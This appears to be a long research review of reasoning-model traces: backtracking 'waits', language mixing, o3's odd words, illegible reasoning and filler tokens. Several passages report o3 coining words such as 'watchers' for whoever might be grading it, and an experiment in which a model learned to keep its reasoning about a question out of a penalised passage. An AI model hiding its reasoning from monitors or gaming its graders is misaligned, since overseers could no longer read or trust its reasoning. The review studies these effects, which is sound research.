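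These results also suggest why *Backtracking is Decorative* might miss a small benefit. If all the checks after the first answer add two or three points of accuracy, removing half of them at random would lower accuracy by only 1 to 1.5 points. At 80% accuracy, reliably detecting a one-point difference takes more than 10,000 attempts under each condition, unless pairing the attempts reduces the noise.

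RL seems to improve these late checks very little. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after RL. The accuracy of the first answer rose by 7.7 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and by 4.6 points in the 32-billion-parameter model, while the contribution of later reflections rose by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. If rewards had selected "wait" mainly because it helped correct finished answers, we would expect larger gains from later reflections.

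Reflection before the first answer could still have improved without the method detecting it, because all of that text counts as part of the first try. If a model writes "wait", finds a sign error halfway through and then reaches the right answer, the method records a correct first attempt and no correction. *First Try Matters* therefore provides strong evidence about double-checking an answer but very little about "waits" in the middle of a solution.

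The models also checked more on easy problems. Magistral stated an answer 9.3 times per trace on MATH-500 and 3.9 times on the harder AIME 2024. This difference is hard to explain if every check is a response to doubt. Checking looks more like a routine that the model runs once it has an answer, and on hard problems more of the text goes into finding one.

### Does the model use its own check?

A check might look useful without affecting the answer. To test this, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, treated each sentence of a reasoning trace as a step. They shifted the numbers in a step by up to three in either direction, or deleted the step if it had no numbers. Then they cut off the trace at that point, added "The final result is", and measured the model's confidence in its original answer.

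Changing only the step can be misleading. Suppose a model calculates 42 and then confirms it by another method. If the confirmation becomes garbled, the model can still rely on the first calculation, so its answer won't change. Zhao and colleagues therefore ran the same test again with the numbers in all the earlier steps changed as well. The question is then whether the intact check can rescue the answer. Their True-Thinking Score averages the two effects:

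score = ½ (|N| + |S|)

N is the change in confidence from altering the step while the earlier steps are intact, and S is the change when the earlier steps are altered too. If altering a check lowers confidence from 99% to 98% with the earlier steps intact, and from 60% to 20% with them altered, then N is 0.01, S is 0.40 and the score is about 0.2. In this example, the check was almost unnecessary while the earlier steps were intact, but the model could use it when they were altered.

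Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less. On the MATH problems, decorative steps made up nearly 60% of the steps for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most were ordinary calculations, so having no measurable effect is not unique to "wait". Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved accuracy.

Some of the decorative steps were checks. In one problem about an octagon, the model found a side length of 4.14 inches, then wrote "Wait, but let me compute" and worked out the same number to more decimal places. Every sentence of that check scored below 0.005. Describing an earlier version of the study, Zhao and colleagues report that about 12% of self-checking steps scored this low for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and 21% for a small Nemotron model. By this measure, a minority of "aha moments" are fake.

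However, the threshold is strict, and a step that scores just above it may still have very little effect. For the distilled Qwen model on AIME problems, steps scored about 0.03 on average, and only 6.4% scored above 0.3.

The test can also miss real effects. The model must answer immediately after each step, so the test doesn't measure any benefit a "wait" would have had through the reasoning that followed it. And if the model has already learned the answer to a problem, garbling a number may not change its answer. Every step would then look decorative, including those the model used the first time.

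Sometimes a model writes a correct check but still gives the wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues collected cases where this happened after numbers in the earlier steps had been altered. They then changed the check's activations by adding a direction that distinguishes influential steps from decorative ones. At best, this recovered the right answer in about 51% of cases. Those checks contained usable information that the model had not used. Some of the recovery may have come from disturbing the model rather than from this particular direction, because random directions also corrected many answers in a related test.

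### Do changes of strategy help?

Repeating a calculation is a weak form of reconsideration. DeepSeek-AI's "aha moment" suggests a stronger form, in which a model abandons a failing approach and tries another. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines how often this happens and whether it works.

The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion, and saved versions throughout training. The smallest model worked on cryptic crossword clues, MATH-500 and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars around a board to free one of them. The other two did only the mathematics. GPT-4o checked more than a million traces for changes of strategy, and its judgments agreed well with those of human judges on a sample. A change counted only if the trace contained a verbal cue such as "wait."

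Only about 6.3% of traces contained a change of strategy, and such changes did not become more common during training. For the smallest model, traces with a change were correct 2.6% of the time and other traces 16.4% of the time. This comparison is misleading because more than four fifths of the changes occurred in Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved whether or not it changed strategy.

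The mathematics results are more informative. Attempts that included a change of strategy were correct 14.4% of the time, compared with 32.7% for those that didn't. Comparing attempts at the same problem reduced the gap from 18 percentage points to about 8, so more than half of it arose because models change strategy more often on hard problems. As with Liu and colleagues' comparison of R1-Zero's answers, the remaining gap may arise because a model changes strategy mainly when an attempt is already failing.

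On crosswords, traces with a change were correct 20.1% of the time, compared with 9.6% for traces without one. After adjustment for clue difficulty, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

These models are also poor stand-ins for R1. Training raised the smallest one's accuracy on MATH-500 only from 31% to 35%, so it had little useful behaviour to reinforce. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also tested R1 itself and found changes of strategy in at most 5% of its traces. Since R1 writes "wait" very often, this suggests the word rarely introduces a new approach. But they recorded accuracy of only about 54% for R1's traces without such changes, whereas Kang and colleagues measured 98.4% for a later version of R1 on the same problems. The length limit or the exact-match marking probably rejected many good answers, so the comparison of R1's accuracy with and without changes of strategy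 is unreliable.

Uncertainty did not predict changes of strategy as *Reasoning Theater* would suggest. Traces with higher average entropy contained fewer changes on mathematics problems, but more on crosswords and Rush Hour. But entropy averaged over a whole trace includes uncertainty about wording, whereas the probe in *Reasoning Theater* concerns only the answer.

Prompting the model to reconsider worked better than relying on it to do so unprompted. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro had the smallest model try each problem again after adding a sentence that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempts corrected 50,574 wrong answers and changed 23,500 right answers to wrong ones.

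Those counts look favourable mostly because the model started with so many wrong answers. It corrected about 23% of its wrong answers and changed about 23% of its right answers to wrong ones. At these rates, a second look would make a model less accurate if it was already right more than about half the time. A stronger model would probably make fewer right answers wrong, but it would also have fewer wrong answers to correct. The gain is therefore better evidence of what another attempt does for a weak model than of what an R1-style model's own "waits" do.

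### Sorting the uses

A "wait" is most likely to be functional when it comes before the model has settled on an answer, because it often accompanies real uncertainty and the reasoning that follows can still determine the result. Huang and colleagues' certainty-guided ban, which mostly left these early uses alone, preserved accuracy far better than banning the words everywhere. But many early uses produce no progress, as with s1.1-32B's frequent rethinks, and researchers have not yet measured how much accuracy falls when only the early "waits" are removed.

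Once the model has settled on a right answer, another check can at best leave it unchanged. Most of the reflections Kang and colleagues counted are probably checks of this kind. In traces where the probe stayed above 90%, R1's reconsiderations don't seem to reflect much doubt. Using "wait" in these cases may be a habit that spread from cases where checking helps.

A late check could still correct a wrong answer the model has settled on, but this seems to depend partly on whether more reasoning can expose the mistake. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) describes models that switch between straightforward and backtracking styles depending on the first few tokens of the trace. Backtracking improved their accuracy on arithmetic with altered assumptions, where a model can redo the calculation, but reduced it on factual questions, where more thinking can't supply a fact the model never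 learned.

Persistent late backtracking is usually a bad sign. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) compared correct and wrong traces on AIME 2024. By one measure, the first backtracking typically came after about 2,000 words in correct traces and 3,000 in wrong ones. In the last part of the trace, wrong traces were in a backtracking-heavy state about 10% of the time, compared with under 2% for correct ones. This comparison matched traces by how far through they were, so the greater length of wrong traces doesn't explain the difference. A run of late "waits" can therefore be a sign that the answer may be wrong, even if the checks don't correct it.

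## Does mixing languages help a model reason?

Switching languages can help when the model handles the new language better, or when the switch preserves the exact wording of a question. But most individual switches don't change the answer, and unprompted mixing hasn't clearly worked better than reasoning in the model's best language.

### A reward for keeping to one language

DeepSeek-AI noticed that its models mixed languages most when the training problems came in several languages. For R1, it therefore added a reward for staying in the target language, which *DeepSeek-R1* defines as

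language reward = words in the target language / all words in the trace

A 1,000-word trace with 30 foreign words earns 0.97. DeepSeek-AI added this number directly to the rest of the reward, in which a correct answer to a mathematics problem was worth 1.

DeepSeek-AI tested the reward's effect by running RL on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with and without it. The share of target-language words stayed stable with the reward and gradually fell without it. The chart's scale starts at 86%, so even without the reward, the model apparently kept at least that much of its text in one language. Accuracy with the reward was comparable on the mathematics benchmark, AIME, and slightly lower on the coding benchmark, LiveCodeBench. DeepSeek-AI published curves without final scores, so the exact size of the coding drop is unknown, but it must be less than the 12 percentage points that the chart covers.

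Li and colleagues cite this drop as a sign that mixing may help. But an extra reward can lower accuracy even if mixing is useless. Suppose a model gets a problem wrong in all eight attempts, four entirely in the target language and four with 10% foreign words. Without the language reward, all eight score the same, so the model learns nothing from them under GRPO. With it, the first four get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, because GRPO divides each score's difference from the mean by the group's standard deviation, however small. Training then reinforces the first four wrong answers as strongly as it would reinforce four correct answers in a group where the other four were wrong.

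How the software counts words might also matter. In a Chinese trace about a program, English function names could count as foreign words, so the reward would discourage the model from naming parts of the code. That would explain why coding suffered and mathematics didn't. A fair control would reward another harmless property of the text, such as the share of short sentences. If accuracy fell just as much under that reward, the drop would not be due to language.

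Mixing also grew in the run with no language reward, although nothing rewarded mixing either. It may have grown because it helped the model, but random drift could also have caused the growth.

### Does RL cause the mixing?

Li and colleagues concluded that RL with verifiable rewards is the stage of training that triggers language mixing. They gave models from different stages the Chinese version of MATH-500:

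| Model | Training after the base | Answers that mix languages | Switches per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 14.8% | 1.98 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning, RL on human preferences | 8.8% | 0.36 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Includes RL with verifiable rewards | 77.4% | 7.22 |
| QwQ-32B | Includes RL with verifiable rewards | 29.2% | 6.20 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Fine-tuning, RL on human preferences | 8.4% | 0.39 |
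| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Zero-RL | 10.9% | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Fine-tuning and RL, with the language reward | 27.1% | 4.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distillation | 21.2% | 1.94 |

The models tuned on human-written examples and human preferences mix little, which makes sense because people prefer to read one language. QwQ-32B-Preview mixes by far the most. The rest of the table is weaker support for the conclusion. R1-Zero, the only model whose training after the base was solely RL with verifiable rewards, mixes about as rarely as DeepSeek-V3. (Its base model can't be used for comparison because its output rambled too much.) The distilled model had no RL but mixes almost as often as R1, so a model can learn to mix by training on another model's traces.

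Longer traces also give a model more chances to switch languages. QwQ-32B switches about once every 586 tokens and its base model once every 668, so most of the difference in how often they switch per trace comes from length. Li and colleagues call their claim about RL preliminary because most of the RL-trained models were also fine-tuned.

Li and colleagues also followed one RL run over time. Tina-Open-RS1 is a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters that other researchers trained further with GRPO. On English problems, 25% of its responses mixed languages at the start, and all did by step 1,800. Over the same steps, its average score rose from 0.32 to 0.69. In the first four versions tested, mixed responses scored higher than monolingual ones, for example 0.44 against 0.28 at the start. Li and colleagues argue that GRPO reinforced mixing because it correlated with success.

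RL clearly made language mixing more common in this model, but the evidence for why is thin. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 64 responses per version. In the fifth version, at step 1,200, the monolingual responses scored higher, but a sample of that size would include only nine of them. The published differences also imply that Li and colleagues compared every response with the average of the whole sample. If the sample covered several problems, some of the gap between mixed and monolingual scores could reflect which problems the model tended to mix languages on.

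### Keeping a model in Chinese

To test whether mixing languages improves answers, Li and colleagues blocked QwQ-32B-Preview from writing any token of the unwanted language, except in formulas. This lowered its accuracy on the Chinese MATH-500 problems from 90.6% to 85.0%, a net loss of 28 correct answers that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The model always wrote its most probable token, so the ban should not change a trace that has no switches. The whole loss would then come from the 77.4% of answers that normally mix languages, and would be about seven points among them.

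However, the ban also makes the model continue from text it would not have chosen, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this alone might lower accuracy. A fair control would block the model's next word equally often, at points where the model was equally sure of it, but allow any other word in the same language. A less intrusive test would sample many continuations from just before a switch and compare those that switched with those that happened to stay in Chinese.

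The same ban, which here confined the model to Chinese, raised its accuracy on Gaokao Cloze, a set of 118 fill-in-the-blank questions from China's college entrance exam. Li and colleagues suggest that the model is better at these questions in Chinese, since they probably appear mostly in Chinese in its training text, but that it switches to English anyway because switching usually helps.

The model's scores when it was free to switch fit this explanation:

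| Problems | Asked in Chinese | Asked in English |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 90.6% | 92.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 36.7% | 53.3% |
| Gaokao Cloze | 87.7% | 84.3% |

On MATH-500, the model scored two points higher on English questions, where it hardly ever mixed languages, than on Chinese questions, where it mixed them often. These results give no sign that mixing Chinese and English works better than using English alone. When the model was confined to Chinese, it scored 7.6 points below its English score, and letting it switch languages recovered 5.6 of those points. The benefit of mixing may therefore come from access to English rather than from mixing itself.

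### One switch at a time

Li and colleagues also tested switches individually. They took a point where the model switched, made it stay in the same language there, and let it finish. They called a switch helpful if only the version with the switch reached the right answer, and harmful if only the version without it did. To get enough cases, they also forced switches at points where both languages were fairly likely. Adding up all their labelled cases gives these shares:

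| Problems | Helpful | No effect | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 8.0% | 81.1% | 10.9% |
| Gaokao Cloze | 14.3% | 75.7% | 10.0% |

About four in five switches made no difference. Among the rest, harmful switches outnumbered helpful ones on MATH-500 and the reverse was true on Gaokao Cloze, which is the opposite of what the bans would suggest. This may be because the counts combine forced switches with natural ones. It may also be due to chance, because any change of wording will flip some answers, whatever the new word means. Li and colleagues did not try swapping words for synonyms in the same language, which would show how many flips to expect from a change of wording alone.

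Some language switches are very unlikely to have a function. In an English trace about an invented currency, the model works out that 56 Drinkets are worth 6 Trinkets. It then repeats this answer in Chinese, calling it the consistent result, and returns to English to finish.

Li and colleagues used the labelled cases to train a probe that predicts from the model's activations whether a switch would help. During generation, they blocked switches the probe predicted to be harmful and forced those it predicted to be helpful. Accuracy rose by 1.62 points on MATH-500 and 2.92 points on Gaokao Cloze, averaged over five random train-test splits of each set.

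These gains are very small. Each test set held about a fifth of the problems, so 2.92 points is less than one extra correct answer out of roughly 24. Li and colleagues also scored the probe's decisions directly, adding a point for each good intervention and subtracting one for each bad one. On Gaokao Cloze, the average was 0.00014 per decision, which is practically zero, so the gain in accuracy there was probably luck. The MATH-500 average was higher, at 0.0056, and the gain is more believable. Even so, showing that the probe had learned which switches help would require a control that intervened equally often at random.

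Individual cases can be hard to interpret. In one published example, a Chinese trace about tangents, the probe changed the word for "elegant" into English. Li and colleagues propose that calling one's own solution elegant sounds immodest in Chinese, and that English avoids this. It seems at least as likely that the choice of word had nothing to do with solving the problem.

### Forcing a stronger language

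The 15-language study by Wang, Lange and colleagues seems to contradict the idea that models should be free to mix languages. The question's language, difficulty and subject all affected how much a model mixed. The researchers then restricted the reasoning to a single script, using the same general method of removing tokens. Restricting it to Latin script (used for English and many other languages) or Han script (used for Chinese) notably improved accuracy.

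This result and the 5.6-point loss can both hold if

accuracy in the question's language < accuracy with free mixing < accuracy in the strongest language

A model that reasons best in English may mix Arabic and English in its trace when it gets a question in Arabic. Restricting it to Latin script moves all the reasoning into English or something close to it, while restricting it to Arabic would stop it from using English. The ban on language mixing that Li and colleagues tested on MATH-500 was like the restriction to Arabic, because it kept the model in what seems to be its weaker language for those problems. Restricting a model to one script is also looser than restricting it to one language, since a model limited to Latin script can still mix English with Spanish.

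The gains also weaken the objection that removing tokens is harmful in itself. However, a ban that pushes a model towards its preferred language probably interferes less often than one that pushes it away.

Wang, Lange and colleagues also found that the mix of scripts in a trace closely matched the mix in the model's internal representations. If a model already represents the problem partly in English terms, an English word in an Arabic trace may only be a symptom of that, even though the choice of reasoning language affects accuracy.

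RL can take this preference much further than mixing. In *LANG*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with ordinary GRPO on mathematics problems in several languages. On the MMATH benchmark, the share of questions it answered correctly while staying in the question's language rose from 28.2% to 30.9% for English but fell from 21.0% to 0.7% for Chinese. Fan and colleagues attribute such losses to reasoning that drifts into English. The same training caused no collapse in Chinese on a second benchmark, PolyMath, so the drift must depend on the questions or how they are presented.

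When Fan and colleagues added a reward for staying in the question's language, the model's average accuracy across ten languages on MMATH reached 26.3%. The starting model scored 23.8%, even when correct answers in any language counted. A model can therefore improve under RL while keeping to one language, though this one might have improved more if it had been free to choose its language.

Their own method rewards the model only if the answer, the format and the language are all correct. A wrong answer in the right language gets no reward. This avoids the side effect of DeepSeek-AI's method, which simply added a language reward.

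### Mixing on purpose

Mixing languages may do more than give a model access to a stronger language. Otherwise, the model should do best by reasoning entirely in that language, and the strongest evidence that it doesn't comes from traces that researchers mixed deliberately. In *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2025) wanted a model that reasons well about Korean questions. They had seen that models reasoning in English often mistranslated the question, then drifted off topic as they lost track of the original wording, and that models reasoning in Korean reasoned worse.

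Son and colleagues therefore had Qwen3-32B write traces that do most of the reasoning in English but keep names, quotations and key terms in Korean. They discarded traces in which Korean characters made up less than 5% or more than 20% of the text. They then fine-tuned two smaller models, each in three versions that reasoned in English, in Korean or in the mixture:

| Model and test | English | Korean | Mixed |
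|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, Korean language and culture | 50.3 | 40.6 | 54.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B, mathematics | 48.1 | 25.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B, general knowledge and reasoning | 52.2 | 42.5 | 53.0 |
| Kanana-1.5-8B, Korean language and culture | 66.2 | 67.2 | 74.6 |
| Kanana-1.5-8B, mathematics | 60.5 | 31.8 | 57.4 |
| Kanana-1.5-8B, general knowledge and reasoning | 64.0 | 53.4 | 64.4 |

The mixture beat Korean in every row and English in five of six. Its advantage over English is most convincing on questions about Korean language and culture, where both models improved and where translation is most likely to lose something. If the mathematics test had 129 problems, as the scores suggest, the mixed version solved ten more than the English version for one model and four fewer for the other. The differences in general knowledge are too small to mean much, especially because Son and colleagues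 evaluated each version only once.

So mixing two languages can be better than using either alone, at least when each serves a distinct purpose. But Son and colleagues used no RL, and their models learned when to use each language from examples chosen by people. Switching to English for "undefined" in the middle of a Chinese sentence is also different from quoting a Korean question exactly.

### Why models switch

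Some terms take fewer tokens in one language than in another. Li and colleagues note that "undefined" is a single token for QwQ-32B-Preview, while two Chinese equivalents take two tokens each. Choosing the shorter term can't shorten answers much. The model's answers to the Chinese MATH-500 problems average about 2,100 tokens and seven switches, so saving one token at every switch would shorten them by about 0.3%. The reward for a correct answer doesn't depend on length anyway.

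A better argument for the English term is that it is more precise. One of the Chinese equivalents can also mean "meaningless", and the other can suggest something that nobody has defined yet, but the context removes most of this ambiguity in a trace about dividing by zero. An English term might still help draw out more of what the model learned about the topic, which would be a small-scale version of reasoning in a language the model is stronger in.

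The idea that models move towards their strongest languages has the most support. It explains why QwQ-32B-Preview switches so often on Chinese questions and so rarely on English ones, why forcing a script can raise accuracy, and why unrestricted RL can end in English. But not every switch is necessarily well timed. Li and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes changes language completely when it is stuck, and often still fails to solve the problem.

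But a preference for strong languages can't easily explain why a model reasoning in English would switch to another language. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in 2026, for deception and sabotage. According to OpenAI's system card, Apollo found that tokens in non-Latin scripts made up 0.55% of the model's reasoning, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. The model could be mixing languages more than this, because the count leaves out foreign words in Latin script, such as Spanish ones.

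According to Apollo Research, these foreign words often make sense in context as replacements for English ones. They are also more common when the reasoning has deteriorated into repetitive loops.

The simplest explanation is that the reward doesn't discourage switching languages. If a foreign synonym doesn't affect the rest of the reasoning, it doesn't change the reward, so its frequency can drift. This also fits DeepSeek-AI's experiment, in which a reward for language consistency kept the model in one language without a noticeable loss in mathematics. But drift alone doesn't explain why foreign words are more common when the model is stuck in a loop. They may be a symptom of whatever has gone wrong, or they may help the model break the repetition.

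The system card doesn't report the model's accuracy both with and without the foreign words. A good test would be to replace each one with its English equivalent and let the model continue, but outside researchers would need special access to run it.

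## What do stock phrases and out-of-place words do?

Some of the odd words in OpenAI's reasoning traces carry meaning, but repeating them at length probably does nothing useful. Outsiders can't remove the words from o3's traces and measure the effect, so the evidence comes from published traces and from experiments on other models. Those experiments show that meaningless tokens can help a model that has to answer immediately, but not that odd words such as "marinade" help a model that can already reason at length.

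### o3's vocabulary

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues identified words that o3 overuses by comparing how often each word appeared in the traces and in ordinary web text. Besides "disclaim", "illusions", "overshadow" and "marinade", they found "vantage", "parted" and "Myself". "Overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as common in the traces.

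Some uses make sense, as when o3 writes in one trace that a developer's rule "overshadows user instruction", where most people would write "overrides". Other uses don't fit the surrounding text. Working on a chemistry question, o3 writes "Ok overshadow." and "Let's marinade." between remarks about a ring-shaped molecule. Sometimes the words make up nearly all of a passage, as in one that 1a3orn quotes: "but vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade".

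Other words changed their meaning during training. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a 2026 post for OpenAI, Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya examined versions of o3 saved during RL on problem-solving tasks, before any safety training. The model rarely wrote "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator" early on. Later it used them more often, and increasingly to refer to whatever might be monitoring or grading it rather than to something in the task. Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual reading to find these words, because they fit into normal sentences where "disclaim" and "illusions" often don't.

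The model also used "Redwood", apparently from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. In five test scenarios, it wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". In another trace, it wrote "Myself (analysis channel)" for its private reasoning.

The word "watchers" has a function in a sentence about what the graders can see, because deleting it would damage the sentence. But "graders" would presumably have worked just as well. The thought in that sentence may affect what the model does even if the choice of word is an accident.

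### Does o3 recognise its own words?

A forum user asked o3 for a new sudoku puzzle and added phrases made of o3's own odd words, such as "disclaim marinade disclaim illusions". o3 planned the puzzle without mentioning them. When the user substituted random words, such as "glitch quantum glitch syntax", o3 commented on them and interpreted them as a stylistic choice. The user tentatively suggested that o3's odd words are meaningless padding that shifts the model's internal state in a simple way.

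The test is very weak evidence because the user showed only one response to each prompt, and a second user's attempts did not clearly reproduce the result. When the second user sent the version with random words, o3's output mentioned only that it wanted "a more glitchy feel", perhaps because "glitch" is a plausible theme for a puzzle. The second user then tried words close in meaning to the originals, including "renounce" and "sauce", and o3 briefly misread them as a request about references.

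OpenAI also shows users a summary of o3's reasoning instead of the full trace, so o3 may have discussed the words in reasoning that users couldn't see. Models encounter a lot of junk text in training and may learn to skip it. The test shows how o3 reacts to the words in a request, which may have little to do with why it writes them in its own reasoning.

The first user later noticed that 100 of the 114 appearances of "marinade" in a collection of published traces were in the phrase "they parted disclaim marinade". This counts against pure padding, which would not need a fixed order. The phrase might have a fixed order because it has a private meaning, but it might also be a superstitious habit, since training reinforces whole sequences of tokens.

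In another informal test, a user asked o3 to think about a string of its own odd words until it worked out what they meant. o3 counted letters, tried the initials and listed synonyms. It then wrote the same 14-word phrase 14 times, ended with "(lol)" and tried something simpler. It never connected the phrase in the question with its own habit of using such words. A model might be able to use a word it can't explain, so this doesn't show that the words have no effect, but the later copies of the phrase seem unlikely to have added anything.

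### Removing text that people can't read

Arun Jose studied 14 reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025). When Jose forced models to use only the legible parts of their traces, accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests that they needed the illegible parts. But when models attempted each of 100 questions 100 times, the more legible attempts were about as accurate overall as the less legible ones, because legibility went with higher accuracy on some questions and lower accuracy on others.

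Here is what the main explanations predict for each test:

| Explanation of the illegible text | Delete it | Compare attempts at the same question |
|---|---|---|
| A new language that works better than English | Accuracy falls | Illegible attempts do better |
| Shorthand for ordinary reasoning | Accuracy falls | No difference |
| Placeholder | Accuracy falls | No difference |
| Superstition | No change, unless the deletion itself does harm | No difference |
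| Breakdown of the model | No change, or accuracy rises | Illegible attempts do worse |

Both results are easiest to explain if the text is shorthand or a placeholder. If it is shorthand, deleting it removes real steps, but plain English could express the same steps. If it is a placeholder, the model needs the extra computation it provides, which legible words would provide too.

The evidence could also fit the idea that odd text is a better language for reasoning, if models used it mainly when an attempt was already going badly. The benefit of the language might then offset the difficulty of those attempts. For the same reason, the evidence could fit the idea that odd text helps a stuck model by pushing failed reasoning further back.

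Researchers could test whether illegible passages are shorthand or placeholders by replacing each token in them with a dot. The dots would still work as placeholders, but they would lose any content that shorthand carried. Schoen writes that in Jose's study, paraphrasing the illegible passages sometimes restored performance. That fits shorthand but doesn't rule out placeholders, because a paraphrase also gives the model more tokens.

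In a comment on 1a3orn's typology shortly before finishing the paper, Jose suggested an explanation between superstition and placeholder. On this view, the strange words aren't part of the reasoning, but the model has come to rely on them, perhaps because each one gives it another round of computation. Jose expected that removing them would make performance worse, "though not much worse". The 53% fall is far larger than Jose expected, so the deletions probably also removed real reasoning or left text the model could not use properly.

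An experiment with a different model shows that deleting text can lower accuracy even when the text has no useful content. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) had Qwen3-235B answer two questions in one response, with a separate reasoning passage for each. They rewarded correct answers to the second question and penalised the model for discussing that question in the first passage. The model learned to fill the first passage with empty text, and answered the second question correctly 96.5% of the time. Deleting the first passage lowered this to 94.4%, but replacing it with a single random token fully restored accuracy.

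### A faulty copy of R1

Some of Jose's most striking examples came from DeepSeek-R1 and turned out to be unreliable. One trace deteriorated into "the number of possible organic products is PHÂN Laoboot". Jose had used R1 through a commercial service that passes requests to different companies, each running its own copy of the model. The writer nostalgebraist repeated the experiment with another company's copy in *r1 cot illegibility revisited* (2026).

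Both experiments used the same 100 graduate-level science questions, without their multiple-choice options, and three attempts at each. GPT-4o rated the traces, with higher scores for text that was harder to read:

| | Jose's provider | nostalgebraist's provider |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
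| Partly correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The new provider's copy wrote almost no gibberish and made fewer mistakes. On the questions whose traces were least legible in the original experiment, its error rate was 48%, against 78% for the original copy. Some improvement was likely on these questions anyway, because choosing the least legible traces also tends to select attempts that went badly by chance. But the new copy also did better overall, and the simplest explanation is that the original provider had set up R1 incorrectly.

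Jose found this convincing and agreed that the paper did not support some of its claims. Jose still thinks that the models got some use from their illegible text, and that the results for Qwen models may depend less on the provider. The two experiments answer different questions, so the illegible text could be worse than readable reasoning but still better than nothing. nostalgebraist doubts that it was better than nothing but did not test this.

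Little evidence remains that R1 develops unreadable reasoning by itself. The 53% result is still worth repeating on properly configured models, with dots and paraphrases as controls.

### Can meaningless tokens help?

The placeholder explanation requires that a model can use tokens that have no content. Researchers have tested this with filler tokens, such as dots, counting sequences and special "pause" tokens.

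A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers. At each layer, it computes a set of activations for the token, using the activations of earlier tokens. If K tokens come before the answer, the model has K sets of activations per layer to work with. Adding M dots increases this to K + M. The dots are identical, but the activations at their positions can differ and can hold intermediate results.

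Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) report in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that, in early tests, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did equally well on common tasks with and without filler. They therefore trained a very small model, with 34 million parameters and four layers, on a puzzle designed to benefit from dots.

The model is given a list of items, each a short string of digits, and must determine whether the list contains three items whose digits sum to a multiple of 10 in every position. For example, 10, 73 and 27 qualify because 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. The model can use each dot to add up one pair of items, then check in the next layer whether a third item completes the set. A list of n items contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 66 for 12 items. On lists of 12 three-digit items, the model reached 100% accuracy with dots and 66%, close to guessing, without them.

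The model learned to use the dots only with special training. When Pfau and colleagues trained it on dots alone, using longer lists, accuracy stayed at about 71%, no better than without dots. The training data also had to include worked solutions that listed the sums of all the pairs, which a model can calculate in parallel. Training on worked solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones failed in eight of nine runs, although most human reasoning works this way.

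Dots also can't lengthen a chain of calculations the way written reasoning can. When a model writes down a result, the result goes back in as a new token and passes through all the layers again, so the next step can build on it. A dot carries no result back, so filler only lets a model do more calculations in parallel.

Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Think before you speak*, gave ordinary language models a new pause token. They inserted it at random places in the pretraining text, then added 10 or 50 copies after each question during fine-tuning and testing. The larger model, with a billion parameters, improved on eight of nine tasks. It gained 18 points on a reading test but only one point on grade-school mathematics, from 7.5% to 8.5%. When they used pauses only in fine-tuning and testing, the gains were smaller and less common, and the mathematics score fell.

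Extra computation may not explain all of these gains. *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics* (2026) argues that pause tokens change what a model learns during fine-tuning, even if they are absent when the model is used. Goyal and colleagues partly tested this by pretraining with pauses and then leaving them out. Only two tasks clearly improved, so most of the benefit in their experiment seemed to require pauses when the model answered.

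### Newer models use filler without special training

By 2025, some large models could use filler text without being trained to. Ryan Greenblatt reports in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025) that when Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer mathematics problems without reasoning, adding text such as "Filler: 1 2 3" raised its accuracy from 45% to 51%. Models released before 2024 did not benefit.

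Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found larger gains in open models. On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. On simple additions, they found that dots, numbers and letters in alphabetical order helped about equally, as one would expect of placeholders, but that scrambled sequences helped less.

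The researchers could also see what the model was doing during the filler. One type of question required it to recall two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, and add them. The activations at the first few dots encoded one number, those at later dots encoded the other, and the sum appeared just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, the activations usually encoded both numbers but not the sum.

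Brauer and colleagues tested whether the model used this information by copying the activations at the dots from one problem into another. In a task with one fact, the answer that matched the copied activations rose from about the 96th most likely to the 11th, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. The activations at the dots therefore contained intermediate computation that affected the result.

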